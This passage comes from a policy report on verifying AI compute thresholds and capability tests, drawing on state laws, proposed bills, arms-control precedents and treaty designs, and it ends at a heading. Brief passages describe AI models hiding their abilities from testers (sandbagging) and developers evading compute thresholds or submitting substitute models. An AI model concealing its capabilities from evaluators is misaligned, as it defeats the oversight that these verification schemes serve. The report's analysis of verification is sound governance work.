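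Ansari argues that the order showed such reporting to be feasible, but accepts that nobody had tested its accuracy against companies that might cheat. Even the claim of feasibility seems generous, because the detailed rules were still proposals in 2024 and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

#### California and New York

State law has filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which regulators can check in audited accounts. These developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so the state should get some information about unreleased models.

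The law doesn't give the state a right to test those models, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting. An engineer with other duties who noticed an undeclared training run might not have the same protection.

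New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, takes a similar approach. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

McCandlish's figures raise a problem for laws that set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If the figures include everything that counts under SB 53, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the California threshold. A larger model could still bring Anthropic under the law, but the duties attached to each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the smaller ones, however accurately their training compute was audited.

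#### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government has turned to voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in which they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that both are due by December 31 and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due.

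A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a company's public safety commitments could help establish a duty of care in a negligence case, and that false claims about its practices might violate advertising or consumer protection law. A court could then order the company to produce internal documents. Such lawsuits would usually come after someone had been harmed or misled, so they are a poor way to find out that a model has just crossed a threshold.

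Congress has three larger proposals before it, though none was law as of December 4. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ most in when officials would get to see a model:

- Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would provide for evaluations but set no binding federal safety standards.
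- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. A developer that wanted to sell its model would have a strong reason to provide good evidence, but approval before release does little about one it keeps to itself.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would have the best chance of learning about unreleased models, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

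None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's reporting and whistleblower rules could continue alongside them.

### Verifiable compute and verified compute

Regulators rely on developers' own compute figures, which undercuts much of the case for compute triggers. Ansari criticizes this reliance and adds that no regime has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run, or has avoided the threshold by splitting or distilling its training. A basic audit would not be difficult, though some of these checks would be.

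A regulator could ask for both kinds of estimate and compare them. Suppose a provider declares a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations by the formula 6 × P × D. If the provider's bills show 30 million H100-hours, the chips ran at about 34% utilisation, which is plausible. If they show 90 million, utilisation was about 11%, and the regulator should ask what else the chips were used for. A dishonest provider could alter its own copies of the bills, so the regulator would also want the cloud company's copies, which the Commission can't demand under *Article 91*.

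Legal powers can help more with evidence of capabilities, because they can make up for the lack of physical traces. An American investigator may be able to subpoena test results, internal messages and testimony, and the EU's evaluation powers can extend to a model's weights. Penalties for false statements make it riskier for a company to submit a weakened model or to deny that it has a better one.

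These penalties deter less when a lie is less likely to be discovered. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a lie will come out, a $1 million fine costs it $100,000 on average, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. At the same odds, a €1.5 billion fine costs €150 million on average.

Employees make discovery more likely, because they may report a hidden model. If 200 people use the model and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Colleagues who share an employer's outlook and own its stock don't decide independently, so the true figure would be lower. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, which should encourage reporting. An employee is also more likely to know that a powerful model exists than whether its training took 9 × 10²⁴ or 1.1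 × 10²⁵ operations.

These tools work less well when the developer itself doesn't know whether its model has a dangerous ability. A company that tested its model carelessly can honestly report that it found none, and a subpoena will turn up only the careless tests. Under the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must run evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so poor testing can itself be a breach. Providers below the compute threshold don't have this duty unless the Commission designates their models, so they have less legal reason to find out whether a model is unusually capable for its compute.

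## Verifying each kind of limit between rival states

A regulator can demand records from a company it suspects of lying and fine it, but a government that suspects a rival of lying can only spy on it, ask to inspect its facilities or leave the agreement. Inspections usually give the best evidence, but states rarely accept them, even when they have nothing to hide.

### What inspectors see besides violations

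Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating can often see other things too, some of which would help an enemy in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation for why arms control is rare, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view because a state could prove that it was complying by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

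In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. The chance of catching a violation must be high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. But the inspections mustn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. If τ (tau) is the chance of detection that a given amount of access provides, an agreement that relies on inspections is possible only when:

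τ_min ≤ τ_max

Here τ_min is the lowest chance of detection that deters cheating, and τ_max is the chance of detection when the monitored state gives as much access as it safely can.

A simplified calculation shows what raises τ_min. If a state would gain G by cheating successfully and lose L if caught, cheating stops paying once τ reaches G ÷ (G + L). When G and L are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough. When success is worth nine times what the punishment would cost, the verifier needs 90%. (The full model also includes the cost of arming and the chance that it fails.)

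Spying alone is sometimes enough to verify a limit. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They never agreed on limits for aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have told which a factory was making, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

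Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. It most protected Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took this obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

Better-designed inspections can raise τ_max. In the 1980s, American negotiators on intermediate-range missiles first proposed inspections of any site at any time, then realized they couldn't accept such inspections at their own factories. They settled on limited inspections and a sensor at one Soviet factory, and the two countries signed a treaty. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

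### What data center inspections and model tests would expose

A rival's AI chips are relatively easy to count when they are in large data centers, but it is harder to find out what they were used for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article about arms control and AI, notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

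Daley places AI computing between missile silos and fermenters, two cases from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognize, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly because countries worried about their companies' secrets.

Inspections can also expose weakness. If China had fewer working chips than American officials believed, honest inspections would reveal the shortfall, just as they would have revealed Britain's empty stores.

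A capability test puts different secrets at risk. A large model's weights would fit on a portable drive, so an inspector with access to them could steal a copy. Testers who fine-tune the model or read its training records may also learn the developer's methods. If the model has military uses, a rival could learn from the test which attacks to prepare for.

Secure evaluation hardware, described earlier, could protect the weights, but the rival would still learn the results of a capability test. A rival can do little in a conflict with a FLOP total, whereas capability results may be exactly what the state wants to hide. For example, by letting a rival measure how well its best model attacks computer networks, a state would reveal how strong it is.

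The tester would learn much less by asking only whether the model's score is above an agreed threshold, provided the parties also limited the number of questions. With ten such questions, each using a threshold chosen after the previous answer, a tester could locate a score on a 0-to-100 scale to within about 0.1 points.

#### Why better monitoring might not help

Some writers expect cryptography to remove most of this problem. An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that the United States and China could verify compliance with a treaty by running agreed code on private data and revealing only the result. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, also argues for cryptographic proofs, and for tests that third parties can replicate.

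Daley is less optimistic because a cryptographic protocol can limit only what its own output reveals. An intelligence agency could still combine that output with satellite images, hiring records and power data. Even a series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs large experiments. A state also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data its rival has stored.

This could create a feedback loop. A state that fears these inferences restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Critics in the other country then demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of espionage. A technically better monitor could therefore make agreement harder.

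Daley proposes that parties test what each monitoring method reveals, including after repeated use and in combination with other data. The inspected state would also be allowed to check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced the information revealed in six narrow verification tasks. No one knows whether the approach would work for a whole treaty against a hostile government.

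### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The nuclear powers had a similar argument over underground tests. Early in 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept and, as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

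In July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit those tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted on it. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, so 150 was probably chosen because it would hardly affect American weapons. The limit did not take effect until April 1976, which left time to test larger designs first.

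#### An error that looked like cheating

An underground explosion shakes the ground, and stations thousands of kilometers away record the waves. Seismologists convert the size of the waves into a magnitude and use a formula to calculate the yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

They determined A and B from explosions of known yield, mostly in Nevada. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the colder rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries it well, so the same bomb would look larger if it exploded in Kazakhstan. The bias correction was meant to remove this kind of error, which American scientists had known about since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

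When the limit took effect, Air Force estimates for some Soviet tests were well above 150 kilotons. In 1977, the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be reasonably sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This made a legal test near the limit more likely to look like a violation. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, even though a series of reviews had found no technical basis for the charge.

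Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the incorrect accusations on the failure to account properly for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* defended the accusations, claiming that the Soviet Union nearly doubled the yields of its tests within a year of a change that lowered American estimates. That would be suspicious if true, but the claim relies on the same disputed estimates.

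Yield estimates also had random error. In 1974, American officials considered an estimate accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have been 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of appearing legal.

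Smaller violations were harder to detect individually. With that error, a 200-kiloton test would have had about a 21% chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. But the chance that five such tests would all appear legal was less than one in 2,000. Repeated measurements reduce random error, but they don't correct an error that affects every estimate from the same site.

#### On-site measurement and ratification

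President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the technicians calculated the yield from the wave's speed. The administration said the result would be accurate to within 30%. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could do about as well if scientists calibrated them for the Soviet site.

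To settle the dispute, specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 and planned an explosion in each country that both sides would measure, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts. At the American test in August 1988, CORRTEX measured 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the limit. The Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismic instruments, which American specialists had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140, the planned yield. American officials said the explosion was clearly below the limit. Van der Vink and Paine note that the CORRTEX readings were still within the method's claimed 30% error. After the Soviet test in September, a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988) declared CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive.

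The two governments then finished much more detailed verification rules. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed on December 11. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits this to the experiment's success. Van der Vink and Paine put more weight on politics, because the American agencies that judged whether the treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. CORRTEX could measure only tests that the other side had announced, so it could not help enforce a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw this as an advantage.

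### How far the comparison with a FLOP limit goes

Analysts verifying a FLOP treaty could repeat the calibration mistake. By Epoch AI's figures, SpaceX's Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt as Huawei's Horinger site. An American analyst who used the Colossus 2 ratio to estimate Horinger's computing from its power use would overestimate it by that factor, and could mistake a legal Chinese training run for a violation.

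A joint experiment could reduce this risk. Each country could train a model with a known amount of compute while the other measured it. A run of 10²² FLOP would take about seven hours on 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, so the experiment could be much cheaper than a nuclear test. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the 1988 experiment as a precedent. Daley also recommends joint testing before negotiators take fixed positions. However, a scientific group spent two decades developing methods for the later ban on all nuclear tests, and AI negotiators may not have that long.

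Both kinds of limit also weaken as technology improves. By the time the test ban treaty was ratified, more accurate missiles had reduced the need for large warheads, and better calculations let designers predict a weapon's yield from a smaller test. Likewise, better training methods let a developer make a more capable model without exceeding a FLOP limit.

The comparison fails in several places, mostly in ways that make a FLOP treaty harder to verify. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test without the testing state's permission because seismic waves cross borders, but they have no comparable way to measure how much computing went into a training run. Satellite images can show computing capacity, but a verifier usually needs access to learn more.

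A weapons program also needed many tests, which gave the other side many chances to detect a pattern. The Soviet Union carried out about 278 underground explosions between 1976 and 1990. With AI, a single illegal training run can produce a model, which its developer can copy. Daley cautions that detecting the run after the model exists provides information but no advance warning. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, so quarterly reports would often arrive too late.

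Compute is easier to keep under a limit than explosive yield, because a developer can count operations during training and stop before reaching it. Bomb designers couldn't predict a yield exactly, so the 1974 treaty allowed one or two slight accidental breaches a year. However, nobody disputed what a kiloton was, whereas the two governments would first have to agree on which operations count.

The comparison is weaker still for a capability limit. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but building the cavity was difficult and might reveal the plan. Hiding a model's ability during a test can take only a little extra training. A joint experiment would help only if each side gave the other models with deliberately hidden abilities, to see whether the other's testers could recover those abilities.

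### Three designs for verification

Proposals for AI agreements differ in what they would limit and in how much new technology they assume. Three of the most detailed are Baker and colleagues' framework, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and MIRI's draft treaty.

| | Baker and colleagues | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | MIRI's draft treaty |
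|---|---|---|---|
| What the agreement limits | Whatever the parties choose, if it involves thousands of chips for months | Several possible subjects, including AI development and use in data centers | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research toward superintelligence |
| Who checks | States, using equipment both sides have vetted and their own intelligence agencies | The participating states | A technical body under a US–China council, plus each country's own agencies |
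| What is ready now | Whistleblower programs, interviews, intelligence | Checks for some agreements, using existing hardware | Chip sales records, on-site inspections, intelligence |
| What needs more work | Secure chips, network taps, power sensors and ways to analyze their data | Verification equipment for data centers, possibly within a few years | Finding the world's existing chips and moving them to monitored sites |

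Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, and several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. One rule they consider would require new models to be tested, before wide release, for their ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. To verify compliance, the parties would need to know that the test was genuine, that it used the right model and that no other large model existed.

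The layers that use people could start soon, but Baker and colleagues think that the chips and devices could probably be circumvented until much more research is done. Secure chips would give the most precise evidence, but the United States would have to trust chips from Huawei and China would have to trust chips from Nvidia, or inspectors would have to scan samples and compare them with the published design. The six layers may also be less independent than they seem, because a government that controls a data center controls its chips, power supply and staff.

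The Oxford report is more confident about the timetable, even though it makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and that they could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. States could verify some agreements with today's hardware, but others would need major investment in new equipment.

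MIRI's much stricter draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By the draft's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training it would be illegal. The draft sets low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. The limits also fit the rule that owners must register any cluster faster than 16 H100s. An unregistered cluster just below that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. It could reach 10²² in 18 days, so the approval rule would be much easier to evade than the ban.

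The treaty would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, so that better algorithms don't make the limits obsolete. Chip records can't reveal ideas worked out on a whiteboard, so the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this ban. The drafters believe the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist. They also accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

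### Asking the people who know

Interviews, whistleblowers and spies can provide evidence about both compute and capability. Inspectors can't use a power meter to find out what a model can do, but an engineer who has used the model may know. These methods can also uncover a model that the developer never submitted for testing.

Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons program for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. This suggests that human sources can reveal what other methods miss, but that inspectors cannot count on them.

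In a whistleblower program, the parties would allow and encourage staff to report violations privately to the verifier. According to Baker and colleagues, how well this works would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were. In the earlier example, 200 people know about a secret model, and if each has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. An employee in a rival state might face prison for reporting, and so might their family. If that cut each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance that at least one would report falls to 18%. A project that relied on AI agents for most of its work would also have fewer people who could report it.

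Interviews let inspectors compare accounts. If a company says that a cluster was used only to answer customers' questions, inspectors could ask its engineers separately what they worked on and look for contradictions. But a government could coach the engineers, and an honest engineer might reveal unrelated secrets. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

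Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other state's consent, but they may be unable to use what they find. If the United States accused China of hiding a particular model, it might expose its source. Coe and Vaynman credit Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson with identifying this kind of dilemma, in which a state that reveals evidence of cheating may find later cheating harder to detect. Other countries would also have to decide whether to believe an accusation without seeing the evidence.

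These sources can help inspectors decide where to look, but none can give an exact FLOP total or measure an ability that the developers haven't noticed.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI safety but have not agreed to verify anything. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the government dialogue to the May 2026 summit in Beijing. It predicts a layered process rather than a treaty and notes that China has no obvious single agency for evaluating advanced models. Under a capability agreement, American testers would therefore have no clear counterpart.

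US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to continue talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House later that month, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They discussed it again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

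An incident alert could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but each government would decide what to report. Unless the other side could check, it would not know whether a missing alert meant that nothing had happened or that the government had chosen not to report an incident. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) found that the US and China each regarded the other as the obstacle.

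The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries share ways of testing whether models can discover new pathogens or evade human control. Neither side would have to hand over a model, and the exchanges might later help the two governments agree on what a test result means. The most sensitive test questions would still be hard to share, because a good test of pathogen design contains information about how to design pathogens.

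On November 24, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how governments could turn broad safety goals into specific claims that a rival can check. They regard methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary, and consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust. They are cautious about timing and say that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and work with governments and industry.

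### Why a state might refuse either kind of inspection

Skeptics of arms control doubt that better technology will help much. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), writing about arms control in general, rejects the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington often avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiations. If a state expects to get away with cheating even if caught, L in the earlier calculation is small, and a high chance of detection may not deter it.

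AI could make the problem worse by raising G. If a government expects the first country with a sufficiently advanced model to gain lasting control over its rivals, it stands to gain far more from success than it could lose from any sanction. If G were 99 times the loss from punishment, the verifier would need a 99% chance of detection, which none of the methods described so far has demonstrated against a determined state. Daley accepts that a country expecting such a lead would have no incentive to join even an agreement that only required members to give warning of large training runs, because the warning would help its rival respond.

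In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except violations, however strong the temptation to cheat. The state that gave up its advantage could receive concessions in return, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. But the model treats arming only as an expense. AI development also produces medicines, software and profits, so a country that stopped would lose these benefits as well as a weapon. Its rival would also have to offer something worth as much as the expected lead and keep providing it.

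The skeptics' case is weaker if neither government is sure of winning. Leading Chinese and American public models were only about three months apart in December, and each side has reason to worry about what the other is keeping private. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact would need shared warning signs and enforceable limits rather than trust. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety cooperation even if it doesn't trust China, share its models or slow its own development. Cooperation on those terms could include incident alerts and perhaps notice of large training runs, but not a ban like MIRI's.

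Political change can also alter what a government is willing to accept. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies.

A state that thinks it is ahead would probably find a capability test harder to accept than a compute inspection. Its rival can already estimate the size of its largest data centers from satellite images, so counting the chips inside may add only moderately to what the rival knows. But a test of the state's best unreleased model could show the rival how far ahead the state is and which abilities to try to copy.

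## Using compute to decide which models must be opened to testing

Outsiders can check compute more easily than capability, but capability is closer to what governments worry about. Many proposals therefore use a compute screen, which is a compute trigger that only selects models for capability testing. The developer of a model that crosses it must let testers find out whether the model is dangerous, but the law doesn't treat the model as dangerous merely because it crossed.

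### From registered chips to legal duties

A complete version has five steps:

1. Owners of large computing clusters register their chips with the verifier.
2. A developer declares any training run that it expects to exceed a compute threshold, before the run starts.
3. The declaration starts a duty to give testers access to the model by agreed dates.
4. Testers check whether the model has certain dangerous abilities.
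5. The result determines the developer's further obligations.

Suppose a developer has registered 20,000 H100s and declares a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about ten weeks and passes a threshold of 10²⁵ after about two. Testers who hear about the run beforehand have time to prepare their questions, and could examine an intermediate version halfway through. If the finished model can't give a novice much help with making a virus, the developer might only have to report incidents and protect the weights. Otherwise, it might also have to restrict who uses the model, or stop training stronger versions.

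The EU AI Act works partly in this way, though it doesn't require owners to register clusters. An earlier text of the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress based the heavier duties on the size of the company, not on what its model could do. According to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on LessWrong, developers would have had to provide transparency and incident reports from the day they trained past the compute line, even if they had no revenue. Only the largest companies, roughly five of them, would also have had to retain a licensed independent verifier.

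Heim and Koessler argue that a cheap, crude measure should trigger light duties, and that costly, definitive duties should depend on a more precise one. A crude measure selects many harmless models, so the duties it triggers should cost developers little. Notifying a regulator meets that test. A ban on release could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so it should rest on evidence about that particular model. They compare this approach to ecological risk assessments by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begin by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed some level. Officials study the risk thoroughly only if it has.

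Heim and Koessler would still let compute trigger a few precautions immediately, such as protecting the weights, as long as the developer could drop these precautions if tests showed they were unnecessary. This makes sense especially for theft, because weights stolen before testing can't be recovered afterwards.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reverses Heim and Koessler's order for the heaviest duty, a pause in development. It proposes that compute alone should trigger the pause, because tests can't find dangers nobody has thought to look for. Test results would only help adjust the compute threshold. The disagreement is mostly about which mistake is worse. Heim and Koessler's order is better if the main concern is burdening harmless models, but if a single missed model could be catastrophic, a pause based on a crude measure may be worth many false alarms.

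### An upper limit on compute and a lower limit on capability

The two kinds of evidence can be written as inequalities:

training compute ≤ computing capacity × time

capability ≥ best genuine test result

A government would most like an upper limit on capability, but neither line provides one. A limit on compute would roughly limit capability if training methods stayed the same, but they improve, so a developer can produce a stronger model each year under the same compute limit. More testing doesn't provide an upper limit either, because a model may be able to do more than it did in any test.

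The two checks are still useful together. The verifier can use the capacity estimate to identify which developers could have trained a model above the screen, and therefore where to expect declarations. If a developer with 100,000 H100s declares nothing for a year, the verifier has a reason to ask how the chips were used, though they may have been running existing models for customers. Testing could not have revealed the missing model, but it is still needed once a model is found, because the chip count doesn't show what the model can do.

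Testers can also learn from a mismatch between the declared compute and the test results. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁶ operations and submits a model that performs like others trained with 10²⁴. The training may have gone badly, the model may be hiding its ability, or the developer may have submitted a different model. Testers could try fine-tuning the submitted model and ask the developer for evidence that its weights came from the declared run.

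The opposite mismatch occurs when a developer declares 5 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that rivals the best in the world. Better methods, distillation or undeclared compute could each explain it. If the developer's chips could have performed at most 8 × 10²⁴ operations in the time available, they could not have carried out a large hidden run, and the verifier can concentrate on the other explanations, including rented chips. Models with the same training compute differ so much in capability that a mismatch is only a reason to investigate further.

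### How many dangerous models the pairing would catch

Consider a hypothetical country with 200 new models, 20 of which have a dangerous capability. A compute screen selects 40 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. Testing finds the capability in 80% of the dangerous models it examines and never wrongly accuses a harmless one. It therefore catches 12 of the 20:

20 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 12

Five of the eight that escape were below the screen, and three passed the test. The table compares this with other ways to spend money, assuming every test costs the same.

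| Approach | Models tested | Dangerous models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, then the 80% test | 40 | 12 |
| The same screen with a perfect test | 40 | 15 |
| A screen that puts all 20 dangerous models among its 40, with the 80% test | 40 | 16 |
| The 80% test on every model | 200 | 16 |

Testing every model takes 200 tests instead of 40 and catches four more dangerous models. The first 40 tests find one dangerous model for every 3.3 tests, while the other 160 find one for every 40. With no extra tests, a better screen would catch as many dangerous models as universal testing, and slightly more than a perfect test would catch behind the existing screen.

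The share of dangerous models caught is the screen's success rate multiplied by the test's, so effort is usually best spent on the weaker stage. In this example the two rates are nearly equal, so raising the screen's rate by ten percentage points catches 1.6 more models, and raising the test's by the same amount catches 1.5 more. If the test found only half of the dangerous models it examined, ten more points on the screen would catch one more model, while ten more on the test would still catch 1.5 more.

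A regulator could also select models that do unusually well on ordinary benchmarks. If it tested 20 more models on this basis and three were dangerous, it would catch 2.4 of them on average, or one for about every eight extra tests. This would take far fewer tests than testing every model, and is probably more achievable than a perfect test.

In late 2024, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, argued for a screen on the grounds that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin many startups and waste thousands of tests on models that foreseeably posed no such risk. That is reasonable, but 40 tests would be worth running to find one model that could help someone start a pandemic. The supply of testers may then matter more than the cost. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that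 the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months. If all 36 worked in teams of that size and at that pace, they could finish 18 tests a year. Testing 40 models would take them more than two years, and testing 200 would take about eleven.

A pass should also give a regulator only limited reassurance. In the example, 28 of the 40 selected models pass, and three of those are dangerous. A model that has passed therefore has an 11% chance of being dangerous, about the same as a model picked at random from the original 200, compared with only 3% for a model below the screen. The regulator has good reason to keep some cheap precautions, such as protection against theft, for models that pass.

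These numbers are invented. In practice, the screen's success rate would be especially hard to measure because nobody would routinely test the models below the compute threshold. A regulator could test some of them at random. In this example, forty random tests would find only about one dangerous model, but they would give some idea of what the screen was missing.

### What an access agreement must settle

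The developer and the verifier should settle the terms of access before the training run begins, when neither knows how the model will score. Once the developer has seen the model's scores, it has a reason to press for terms that suit them.

The first issue is timing, because a developer's staff may use a model throughout a six-week test. The agreement should set dates for testing at least one intermediate version and the final version, and specify whether anyone may use the model before testing ends. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external use, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

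How much access testers need depends on the trigger. If lawmakers are worried about what a thief could do with the weights, testers need to fine-tune the model, so an account on the public interface is not enough. The agreement should also specify how much computation the testers may use and who pays for it. The European Commission's July regulation on evaluations ties access to the purpose of the evaluation and prohibits technical constraints that would seriously impede it.

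The parties also have to agree on a tester, or on who chooses one. The SAFE AI Act would give the job to government staff, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organizations. A developer that hires its own verifier may be tempted to pick a lenient one, even from a list of licensed organizations. Under the EU regulation, the Commission appoints the experts. A provider's objection can end an appointment only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, so the provider can't easily delay a test by challenging one expert after another.

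Confidentiality terms should distinguish between what testers may publish and what they may tell the regulator. A developer can reasonably ask testers to leave its training methods out of a public report. But if it can also stop them from giving the regulator their results, the test can't trigger any obligations. The EU regulation requires experts to have adequate security procedures and lets the Commission dismiss those who don't maintain them.

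Retesting every small update would be impractical. Heim and Koessler suggest testing enhanced versions periodically and whenever they amount to a new model family. The agreement should probably also require a new test when the developer adds powerful tools or greatly increases the computation available for each answer, since both can change a model's score substantially. Under the EU regulation, the Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider gave it incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

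Finally, the agreement needs a way to resolve disputes, especially over scores close to the trigger. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted evidence, but its own employees can't. The agreement should also say which rules apply during a dispute. If a dispute suspends the new obligations, a developer with a dangerous model has an incentive to start one.

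### When refusing access counts against the developer

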